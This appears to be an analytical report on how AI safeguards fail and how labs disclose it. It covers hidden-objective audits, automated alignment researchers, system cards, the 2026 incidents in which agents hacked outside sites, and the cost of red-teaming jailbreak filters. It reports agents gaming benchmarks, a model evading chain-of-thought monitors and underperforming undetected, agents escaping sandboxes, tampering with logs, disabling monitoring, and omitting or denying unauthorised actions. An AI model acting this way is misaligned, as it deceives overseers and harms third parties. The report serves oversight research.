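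In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a flaw planted in a model. One group trained the model to pursue high scores from reward models, the programs that rate its answers during training, including by exploiting their mistakes. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

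Three of the four teams found it. They did so only after getting access to the training data, according to Datamation's 2025 news report *AI Models Can Now Scheme against Creators, OpenAI Study Reveals*. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed. SAEs, which had disappointed DeepMind on a different task, helped some of the successful teams.

The result is only limited evidence of how often such a search would find a problem. Three of the four teams succeeded, which would be compatible with a detection rate anywhere from 19% to 99% even if all four had had equal access. The teams also knew they were taking part in an exercise, so they had more reason to keep looking than auditors who expect to find nothing. And a planted objective may be easier to find than one that developed by accident.

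Outside auditors are often in the fourth team's position, with a chat window and no training data. A company that wants the best chance of finding a hidden objective may therefore have to rely on its own staff or show outsiders material it normally keeps secret.

### How independent can an internal team be?

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team has this sort of access. Evan Hubinger, who leads the team, announced it in January 2024. Anthropic has asked it to red-team the company's own alignment techniques and evaluations, and to show by experiment how they could fail.

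A separate team of stress-testers doesn't have to switch from building a method to breaking it. Its incentives are also much closer to those of outside re-testers, because it succeeds when it finds a failure, while a failure is bad for the developers' next paper.

The team is independent of the method's developers but not of the company. Anthropic pays its members, and an employer can influence which methods they test first, how much computing power they get and what they may publish. The Defense Science Board's warning about red teams that try to work out what the sponsor wants applies here too. Even if nobody suppresses a report, staff who own shares in the company or like their colleagues may spend less time on the test that would delay a product launch.

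Hiring another organisation only partly solves this. OpenAI writes that Apollo led the evaluations and analysis, which is better than having the developers judge their own training. But Apollo also built training environments for the method, so it was testing something it had helped to make, and both teams had access to the training and test data. OpenAI controlled the access that made the work possible and has since renewed the partnership. An outside tester that depends on a company for future access has its own reason to stay on good terms with it.

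So readers learn very little from the word "independent" in a report. They need to know who chose the methods and tests, who could see the training data, who paid, and who could stop publication. A company could make an internal team independent on most of these points, for instance by promising in advance to publish the team's findings whatever they are, with dangerous details removed. Making the team independent of the company's financial success would be harder.

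### Automated researchers

AI agents can now search for safety methods as well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had them try to reduce ten problems in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), prompt injection and privacy violations. The work came out of Anthropic and its fellows programme, so Anthropic was assessing agents built from its own model.

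For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, got back its scores on three to five benchmarks, and then tried again. The agents never saw the test questions. Researchers also kept one *held-out* benchmark secret for each problem, to check whether the methods worked beyond the tests they were tuned on.

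The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten problems. Chen and colleagues then used the held-out scores to help choose a method to test on larger models and in Petri, an automated audit in which one AI invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another. Because they had used the held-out benchmark for this choice, they treat only Petri as the final test. Many papers don't clearly separate the scores used to choose a method from the final test results. In the Petri audits, the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every problem and conversation length.

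Even the best methods did not fully solve the problems they targeted. In one set of audits, where 10 is the worst score, the winning method for prompt injection lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1, but the one for deception lowered it only from 7.5 to 5.7. For sycophancy, the agents' best method closed 26% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect benchmark score.

The paper also reports a failure. When agents working on prompt injection could see their score on only one benchmark, their winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. Of two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other. Three larger experiments on jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of refusing) gave similar results, with almost none of the improvement carrying over to benchmarks the agents hadn't been trying to improve. This is more useful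 than a general warning about overfitting to anyone who wants to copy the method, because it shows which part of the set-up they can't leave out.

The check on general ability is weaker. The chosen methods made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Every drop passed the check, which would usually miss a fall of up to about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but can't show that ability is unchanged. The ten results together are stronger evidence of harm than any one of them. If the true effect were zero and the cases were independent, all ten scores would fall about 0.1% of the time. The cases aren't fully independent, because they involve only five different models, but even five falls in five would happen only 3% of the time.

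A monitor, again Claude Opus 4.8, confirmed that the agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping that random variation would raise its score, which is like testing a model on ten test sets and publishing only the best result. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a plan that broke the rules. The researchers excluded all 39 attempts, but readers can't tell how many others the monitor missed.

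Two features of the project would help with failure reporting elsewhere. Each agent had to describe its method before seeing the result, and the system then locked that description so the agent couldn't change it afterwards. The researchers also know how many methods the agents tried. They point out that the best of roughly 150 scored methods will look better than it really is, which makes their comparison with human researchers less impressive. The 28 human participants each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and couldn't use a score to improve it.

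A later version of Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* has a narrower title and narrows several claims. Anthropic's blog still carries the original.

| Topic | Blog version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures" | "Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures" |
| General ability, in the main results | The chosen method "preserves" it | The chosen method "largely preserves" it |
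| What the human researchers developed, in the abstract | "methods" | "one-shot methods" |
| What decides whether a fix works | "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" | "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations" |

All four changes make the paper more accurate. The main numbers and stated limitations stayed the same, and both abstracts already restricted the conclusion to well-characterised failures, so the revision mostly made the title match the evidence. But many people read only the title, and from the old one they would have concluded that the agents could fix alignment failures in general. The current version still has some strong wording, such as the claim that the agents "reliably" improve their scores on every problem.

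In both versions, the authors say they haven't tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training, or whether the methods damage abilities outside mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. The approach also needs a benchmark or an automated audit to score each attempt, so agents can't work on a failure that nobody has noticed yet.

### Which self-criticism gets published

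These researchers were more candid than they had to be. Redwood publicly lowered its opinion of its own project, DeepMind reported a poor result for a method it had promoted, and OpenAI published the chat result that made its training look less effective. Readers can usually believe such admissions, because researchers gain little from inventing problems with their own work. But there may have been worse failures that they didn't report.

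Most of the admissions also appear alongside a positive result. Redwood's first paper had a filter that was harder to fool, OpenAI had a thirtyfold reduction, and Chen and colleagues had improvements on all ten problems. It's easier to publish "our method helps, but here is where it fails" than "our method doesn't help", for the same reasons that researchers leave other negative results unpublished. DeepMind's report is closer to the second kind, but it came from a well-known team at a large company, and a junior researcher with the same result might not have written it up.

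Selective reporting is probably weaker where either outcome would have been interesting. If all four of Anthropic's teams had missed the hidden objective, that would also have made a striking paper, perhaps a more widely read one. Anthropic might have hesitated to publish it, but the researchers would have had a strong reason to. Researchers have no such reason to publish a routine test in which a new filter is slightly worse than the old one.

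Concern for its reputation can also lead a lab to report some failures more openly than others. Admitting modest problems makes a lab look trustworthy, which helps when it wants people to believe its more important claims. It can get this benefit by reporting failures in research prototypes, where an admission does little damage. Redwood's filter screened fan fiction, OpenAI's anti-scheming training was an experiment on modified models, and Anthropic had built the model with the hidden objective for the exercise. None of these reports reveals a failure in a safeguard that was protecting the public at the time. A company disclosing that kind of failure would have to worry about customers, regulators and attackers.

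## What AI companies disclose when safeguards fail

AI companies report failed safeguards mainly in system cards and incident reports. A *system card* describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards, and the developer usually publishes it with the model. The company plans these tests, so it could report every result and give proper failure rates, but it may never have tested for the failure that later occurs. An incident report describes an actual failure, but readers rarely know how many similar failures the company missed or did not disclose.

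### Early red-teaming reports

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* examined six red-teaming exercises from before 2024, on models including GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude 2, and found no common standard for reporting them. Some testers looked for a specific danger, such as risks to national security, while others only had to find "harmful" behaviour. Two exercises lasted six or seven months. Crowdworkers in other exercises had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to whichever kind of failure was easiest to produce.

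Only three of the six reports gave examples of the harmful behaviour, and only one came with its full set of 38,961 attacks. All six exercises found problems, but none led to a decision not to release a model, and readers often couldn't tell whether the developer had dealt with the problems. The paper accepts that some details could help attackers, but recommends that reports at least name the important risks that testers knowingly left untested. The six cases came from a search of reports and news stories, so the paper can't cover exercises that nobody wrote about.

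At least one of these findings is now out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

### What the STREAM standard asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reporting benchmarks that test whether a model knows enough to help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. The checklist has 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading.

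In any failure report, developers should state the number of test items and runs, the uncertainty in the scores, and which safeguards were active. They should also state what results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered this in advance. Without this information, readers can't tell whether the test was severe in Mayo's sense. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer should show it to an independent third party and include that party's statement in the report.

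STREAM assesses only how a company reports its tests, so a company could meet every criterion with a poor test that it described properly. The first version also leaves out red-teaming, so a perfect score wouldn't show that a company had reported the failures its red team found.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19. All three reports missed the same seven criteria. None printed an example question, fully described how testers had tried to get the model to perform at its best, or specified what results would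 have overturned its conclusions.

The version of a test that a company uses can change what a score means. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, so a reader could easily have concluded that the new model was no more dangerous than the old one. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. On a harder version, in which the model has to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. This wasn't concealment, because OpenAI stated which version it used and the test's developers only recommended the harder one later.

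All three scorers had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others might score some items differently. They sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finishing. They also chose reports that were unusually detailed for spring 2025. Some other companies had published no report for their main models, so the industry average was probably worse. Reed and colleagues have the impression that reports have become more detailed over time.

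OpenAI's 2026 system cards show where a new model does worse than an old one. The *GPT-5.5 Instant* card compares the model with its predecessors on eight kinds of forbidden content, using difficult prompts. Six scores are lower than those of GPT-5.3 Instant, the previous model. OpenAI marks only the drops for gore (from 0.867 to 0.703) and sexual content (from 0.857 to 0.806) as statistically significant. The score for hate fell more than the one for sexual content, from 0.904 to 0.827, but isn't marked. This could happen if the hate category had fewer test cases, so an unmarked drop may still be real.

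OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* warns against comparing scores from successive system cards to see whether safeguards are improving, because the company keeps changing its policies, graders and test sets. Only scores in the same table are generally comparable.

### A disclosed weakness in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the seven most important facts about the launch, and the fifth is that the model has become harder to monitor. Models like Astra write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they act. A monitor that reads this reasoning can detect misbehaviour only if the reasoning shows signs of it.

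Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly in a test without being detected, and it sometimes got acts of sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI says it found no reasoning hidden in code. It also stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security and safety rules less often than Sol in its alignment tests overall.

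This is a fairly good failure report because OpenAI names the safety method, the conditions under which it failed and the model it was compared with. But in the overview, OpenAI reports that monitoring got worse without giving failure rates for the monitors. The overview also sounds milder than the full system card, which reports a "substantial decrease", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

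The weakness also makes one of the good results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If each model had misbehaved in 100 tasks, and the monitor had caught 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's, Astra would have received half as many flags despite misbehaving just as often. OpenAI's other tests also favour Astra, so missed cases are unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the number of flags alone doesn't show whether Astra misbehaved less.

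OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* launch page reports another test, which the company built after its agents attacked another firm in July. It measures how often a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in 0%. Astra's result is more impressive because Sol's shows that the test can produce failures, but the failure rate it can rule out depends on the number of cases. The test also covers a failure that OpenAI already knew about. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI delayed later that month, had again shown unauthorised behaviour.

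### Incidents in 2026

The July attack was one of many cases in 2026 in which AI agents entered or interfered with real computer systems without permission, mostly during testing or training. The main safeguard that failed was the *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to keep an agent away from the outside world. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, OpenAI's agents worked around their restrictions, while Anthropic, Google and Meta blamed misconfigured test environments.

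The table lists the incidents in order of disclosure. Most dates come from the Associated Press timeline. The dates for OpenAI's later disclosures come from Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA vulneraron sitios* (2026), The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* and Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A dash means these accounts give no date.

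| Incident | Event | Company knew | Public | Who disclosed it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI company | 8–13 July | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face (OpenAI followed on 21 July) |
| Anthropic models broke into three organisations | From April | – | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta model broke into another company | – | – | August | The Information, a news site |
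| Google's Gemini broke into three companies | May | – | 18 September | Google, after a newspaper's inquiry |
| OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic model sent a false murder tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | – | 9 October | Anthropic |
| OpenAI model took hospital data from a government website | 17 June | 13 August | 15 October | OpenAI |
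| OpenAI model used a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | 25 September | 15 October | OpenAI |
| OpenAI grading model tried to file fraudulent reports | 6 October | – | By 16 October | OpenAI |

Outsiders disclosed or prompted the disclosure of four of these nine incidents. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled. The Associated Press lists the Meta incident as Meta's own disclosure, but Tom's Guide reports that Meta was confirming a story in The Information.

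Irregular, an outside testing firm, ran the tests in the Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents, and its spokesperson said Meta's incident involved the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. The three incidents are therefore not independent evidence, and counting them separately would exaggerate how often companies make this sort of mistake.

OpenAI also chose not to disclose one incident, in which its agents took over a German-language wiki about coding from mid-May onwards, reportedly making more than 15,000 edits. Outside researchers published the evidence. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had not disclosed the incident because it was similar to ones it had already shared, and that it was "past time" to set standards for such decisions. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety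 incidents* that on 16 September the company released six reports together with a new reporting process.

Outsiders have kept finding cases since then. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) describes previously undisclosed attacks on Australian government sites, an American data site and the University of New Mexico. Transluce, a research lab, also found failed attempts on a Canadian government website in May and June. It couldn't confidently attribute these to OpenAI, although they resembled earlier activity by the company's agents. Outside evidence is commonly limited in this way, because a website's owner can see an attack but often can't tell whose model made it.

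In November, California sued OpenAI. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports the state's allegation that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the July attack. The figure is still unproven, but the lawsuit might bring out records that OpenAI hasn't published.

### OpenAI's report and METR's investigation

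The Hugging Face incident is the best documented of these cases. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on it, and Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published their own investigation, which OpenAI had requested. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the Redwood Research and METR report is 91.

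OpenAI's report covers more, including its plans for better security, monitoring and training, and contains some unflattering admissions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or didn't act on several warning signs in the weeks before the attack. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May.

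OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that the guardrails on its commercial products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. This may well be true, but OpenAI made the assessment itself, after the event. If it is true, the company had a safeguard that could have caught the agents and wasn't using it where they were running.

The outside investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, had much better access than most auditors. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. It also states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Companies can have good reasons for redactions, but without a statement like this readers can't tell whether the missing parts matter.

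The investigation found that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated from the others, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the initial explanation was that they wanted to steal the solutions. Better protection for the solutions wouldn't prevent another attack by agents that were after something else.

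Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, adds in a summary with the same title that the agents tried to tamper with logs. An investigator who has only the logs would need to know whether any of these attempts succeeded. The three investigators couldn't have read 70,000 messages and files closely in six days, so they presumably relied on samples or software to find the important ones.

The bigger restriction was that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7–13 July, which they mostly did. They could check what the agents did during the attack, but much less of what OpenAI had seen and failed to act on in May and June, for which readers depend largely on the company's own report. A commenter under the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent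 investigation. The commenter wanted access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. That would be better, though six days and an open statement about redactions are still far more than outsiders had for the other incidents in the table.

### How long disclosure takes

A company can disclose a failure late because it didn't notice the failure or because it didn't publish what it knew. OpenAI took 57 days to notice that a model had taken the hospital data, and another 63 days to disclose it. It took 91 days to notice the use of the wallet, but only another 20 days to disclose it. Better monitoring would have shortened the time OpenAI took to notice each failure, while a disclosure deadline would have affected only the time between noticing and disclosing.

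For most of the other incidents, the dates aren't precise enough to separate late discovery from late disclosure. Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI took too long to reveal the Medicare incident. OpenAI reportedly told his government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event, but it could have learned of the incident well before that. It can also be unclear when a company "knew" about an incident. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had warning signs weeks before the attack but didn't link its agents to Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended.

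OpenAI disclosed the grading model's fraudulent reports within ten days, while the June incidents took about four months. This comparison would make recent disclosure look faster even if OpenAI hadn't improved, because any recent incidents it is slow to disclose aren't public yet. Suppose a company takes between zero and five months to disclose each incident, with every delay equally likely, and never gets faster. By the end of October, readers would know about only a fifth of the incidents from the start of that month, with an average delay of about two weeks. They would know about all the incidents from the start of June, with an average delay of two and a half months. To see whether OpenAI has become faster, readers would need to compare incidents once the same amount of time has passed since each.

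### Why there is no failure rate

Several totals have appeared in public, but they count different things:

- OpenAI had 19 incidents on its disclosure page by mid-October, according to Forlini.
- It had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September that its models might have affected them, according to Tom's Guide.
- OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in late September, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*.

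One incident can affect many organisations, and many of the tens of thousands may turn out to be harmless, so dividing 19 by any of the larger numbers would not give the share that OpenAI disclosed. But the published reports are clearly only a selection. OpenAI says the six reports it released in September weren't meant to show how often its models misbehave.

Anthropic came closest to providing the numbers for a failure rate when it said it had found its three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, but an incident may involve several runs, and the review may have missed some incidents. The average could also be misleading. If, for instance, the sandbox had failed in only 500 of the runs and accidentally given them internet access, three incidents would be a rate of one in 167 among those runs.

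The way incidents become public also makes the public record unrepresentative. OpenAI left out the wiki case because it resembled earlier ones. A company that publishes only new kinds of failure gives readers a good idea of the variety but hides how often the common ones recur. Outsiders mostly discover failures that leave traces on other people's systems, and have almost no chance of discovering one that stays inside the company, such as the two October cases in ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

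Even a full list of public incidents wouldn't be enough to explain them. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that existing incident reports rely largely on public data, which excludes sensitive records such as an agent's reasoning or browsing history. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation. A systematic log would also provide the missing count of failures, though only of those that somebody noticed.

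### More failures or better detection

OpenAI disclosed far more incidents in September and October than in the spring, but most of them had happened in May or June. It found two of the June cases on 13 August by rerunning its monitoring system on old training records. The number of disclosures in a month is therefore a poor measure of how many failures happened in that month.

The number of reported incidents can rise even as failures become rarer. If a company has 40 incidents a month and detects 10% of them, it finds four. If it halves the number of incidents and detects 60%, it finds 12. Readers who see only the reports would think its safeguards had become three times worse. Something like this could be happening at OpenAI, which says it has blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation and now monitors all of that traffic. More capable models could also be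 causing more incidents, and the published reports can't show which effect is larger.

Detection matters especially here because the agents often don't report what they did. In both the hospital and the wallet case, the model left the unauthorised step out of its final answer. An automated grader also marked some of the hospital model's answers correct, so a company that relied on final answers and grades could have missed the problem. In the October monitoring cases, agents weakened the systems meant to report them, and one agent then denied doing so.

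The same problem affects comparisons between companies. Google reported three break-ins and OpenAI reported 19 incidents, but this doesn't show that Google's models are safer, because Google may have searched less or published less of what it found. A fairer comparison would run the same monitor on comparable samples of old and new activity and publish the share flagged in each. OpenAI's simulation with 54,000 coding tasks resembles this. However, the monitor would have to be equally good at catching both models, and OpenAI's own tests suggest that Astra is harder to catch.

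## What it costs to red-team a new method

Red-teaming a safety method means paying for testers, computing and access to a model. Someone also has to check the reported failures, and most of the work has to be repeated after each repair. Developers rarely publish these costs. Some of the best public figures come from Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model generates from a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content.

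### A bug bounty and a public demo

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug bounty, a program that pays testers for the failures they report. The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype of the filters. The testers' task was to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single technique that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000, depending on their success rate.

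According to Anthropic's announcement of the same work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people took part over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours each. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. When an answer had to be about as detailed as an unguarded model's to count, nobody got answers to more than six of the ten questions.

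Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a universal jailbreak as the goal, because a technique that works on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. This is a fair criticism of the headline result, but the paper does report that testers got some harmful information past the filters.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public spend a week trying to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Four of them succeeded on all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of their techniques universal and another borderline.

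Anthropic paid those four a total of $55,000, or about $15 per hour of testing, and the other 335 participants won nothing. Prize money is therefore a poor guide to what a developer would pay to hire people for the same work. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, the testers' time would have cost $370,000 for the demo and about $470,000 for the bounty.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the staff time or computing cost of the two exercises. Anthropic thanks three outside organisations, including the UK AI Safety Institute, for red-teaming other prototypes, but doesn't give their hours or fees. The cost of access to the model is also hard to see. Accepted testers in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which is still running, can use a model for free. Outsiders without such an arrangement would normally pay for their own queries, and the operator might close their accounts.

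### Checking the reports

During the bounty, one tester appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues found that the filter had caught the harmful answers, but a fault in the surrounding software then let through up to 128 more tokens (pieces of words). They didn't count this as a failure of the filter, which is reasonable if the claim concerns the filter alone. A user of the whole product would still have received text that the filter was supposed to stop.

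Checking every answer by hand would be very expensive, so Anthropic had Claude grade the demo submissions. The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and about 10% on one question. Anthropic estimates that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if graded again. That rate is small, but the main result depended on so few people that one wrong grade could have changed the number who passed. Anthropic therefore re-graded the submissions of the two participants who had got stuck on the last question.

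### Testing again after each repair

A repaired method needs a new search for failures, because repeating the old attacks won't reveal any that the repair introduced. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report such a search on later versions of the filters. They counted a failure as serious if one technique got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

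| Version | Testers' queries | Serious failures |
|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 |
| One filter that reads the question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious chats to a better one | 569,000 | 5 |

Testing the three versions took almost 1.5 million queries, and testing the final version alone took more than 1,700 hours. Four of the 13 failures in the first row worked on all eight questions, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours to find each of those four. The second version had only one such failure, which took 100 hours to find. By comparison, Redwood's contractors needed less than an hour to fool its injury filter.

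Even this much testing can't settle which version is better. In the first two rows, the second version appears to fail about half as often as the first. But if the two were equally easy to break, testers would still have about a 25% chance of finding two or fewer of the 15 failures in the second version. (This treats the failures as independent, which they probably aren't.) For an 80% chance of detecting a true halving of the failure rate, testers would need to find nearly 70 failures, which would take about five million queries at these rates. Developers who want to know whether a repair helped may need far more testing than it took to find the original problem.

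The standard also seems to have changed between versions. For the first two, Cunningham and colleagues counted techniques that answered all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. For the later two, they report that no technique in the tests gave detail *similar* to an unguarded model's on all eight, which is harder for attackers to achieve. In a footnote, they add that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the third version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty had found none, so its result depended heavily on who did the testing.

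### When to stop

Testers tend to find the easy failures first, so each extra hour usually produces fewer new ones. Suppose a method has ten easy failures that would each take a team 100 hours to find on average, and ten hard ones that would each take 2,000 hours. If the team looks for all of them at once, it should find about 11 failures in the first 300 hours and fewer than two in the next 300. About seven failures would remain after those 600 hours, even though the search would look almost finished, and they aren't necessarily the harmless ones.

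Red-teamers can reasonably stop when finding the next failure would cost more than it is worth, but stopping for that reason isn't evidence that few failures are left.

To claim that a method is hard to break, a developer needs many hours of testing without a success. If every hour has the same chance of success, about 3,000 hours without one are needed to rule out, at the usual 95% level, an average time to success of 1,000 hours or less. This is the rule of three again, with hours in place of test cases. By the same calculation, the 1,700 hours of testing on Anthropic's final version rule out an average below about 570 hours, but only for testers like those who took part.

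The worst stopping rule is probably to keep testing and repairing until a round finds nothing. Every project that follows it ends with a clean round unless the money runs out first. Even if there is always another flaw to find, and each round has a 50% chance of finding one, three-quarters of projects will have a clean round by the second. Readers need to see all the rounds, and preferably a number of hours or attempts that the developer set in advance.

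Anthropic had announced that its demo would last seven days. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, so if the demo had ended then, Anthropic would have reported that nobody had. Persistence alone may not explain why that changed, since Anthropic announced the prizes only on the third day.

Stopping early can also spoil a comparison. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* compares how often two defences fail on the same harmful requests with how often two runs of a single attack succeed on the same requests. After two runs against one of its two models, no pair of defences exceeded this baseline, matching the result on the other model. After a third run, eight pairs exceeded it, and the baseline had become too unstable to use.

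### Estimating what is left with two teams

When two teams search separately, the overlap between the failures they find can give some idea of how many failures nobody has found. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by trapping twice and counting how many animals they catch both times.

Suppose the first team finds 12 failures, the second finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second team found half of the first team's failures, so it presumably finds about half of all failures. If its 10 are half of the total, the total is 20:

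$$\hat N=\frac{12\times 10}{6}=20$$

Together the teams have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different failures, so about four are left to find. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and the upper end of a standard approximate 95% interval is about 25 total failures, which would leave nine. The teams also have to agree on what counts as the same failure. If two prompts exploit one weakness, counting them separately can change both the overlap and the total.

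The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that all failures are equally easy to find. The second assumption is usually false. Suppose a method has ten easy failures and ninety hard ones, and each team has a 90% chance of finding any easy one and a 10% chance of finding any hard one. Each team finds about 18 failures, and both teams find about nine of the same ones, nearly all of them easy. Because of this overlap, the formula implies that each team found half of all the failures. It gives an estimate of 18 × 18 / 9 = 36, when the true total is 100.

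Data from the layered-safeguards study show how large this error can be. The study ran the same automated attack three times against a guard model, a filter that checks both requests and answers. The published figures imply that each run got 3 of 100 harmful requests past the guard, and that any two runs had one or two of these in common. Treating two runs as two teams gives an estimate that five to nine of the requests can get past the guard. But a different automated attack got 17 to 22 of the same 100 requests past it in each run.

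It therefore makes sense to choose teams with different methods and backgrounds. But if they specialise so much that they rarely look for the same failures, their findings overlap less and the estimate of how many failures remain comes out too high. Readers should treat the estimate as a rough check on whether a search is nearly complete, and give more weight to a high estimate than to a low one.

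### What automation saves

Automated attacks are much cheaper per attempt than attacks by people. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts to test an improved version of its 2025 filters, and found that the filters cut the jailbreaks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Developers can rerun such a test after every repair at little extra cost. Automated audits such as Petri also save people the time of inventing test situations.

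A larger automated search isn't always more effective. In the layered-safeguards study, one attack tried a median of 720 candidates per request and another tried only 24. The smaller search did better against the guard model, which stopped about 81% of its attacks but 97% of the larger search's. Against the other six defences, the larger search succeeded 65–75% of the time and the smaller one 7–24%. Researchers who had the budget for only the smaller search would therefore have greatly overrated those six defences, while running only the larger one would have led them to overrate the guard model.

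Mistakes in automated grading matter even more. The study's main grader refused to judge 240 of 8,003 responses, and a second grader classed 167 of those as successful attacks. Counting these refusals as failed attacks would have understated the success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the defences. Anthropic's grader also refused to judge some submissions, so the problem doesn't seem limited to one study. A model trained to avoid harmful content may be most likely to refuse when the attack has worked.

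A person then labelled 618 responses, mostly ones that were difficult for the automated graders, and judged 494 of them to be successful attacks, whereas the graders had counted 402. These figures don't give the error rate for ordinary responses, and the only annotator was one of the paper's two authors, but they suggest that developers still have to budget for people to check the difficult cases.

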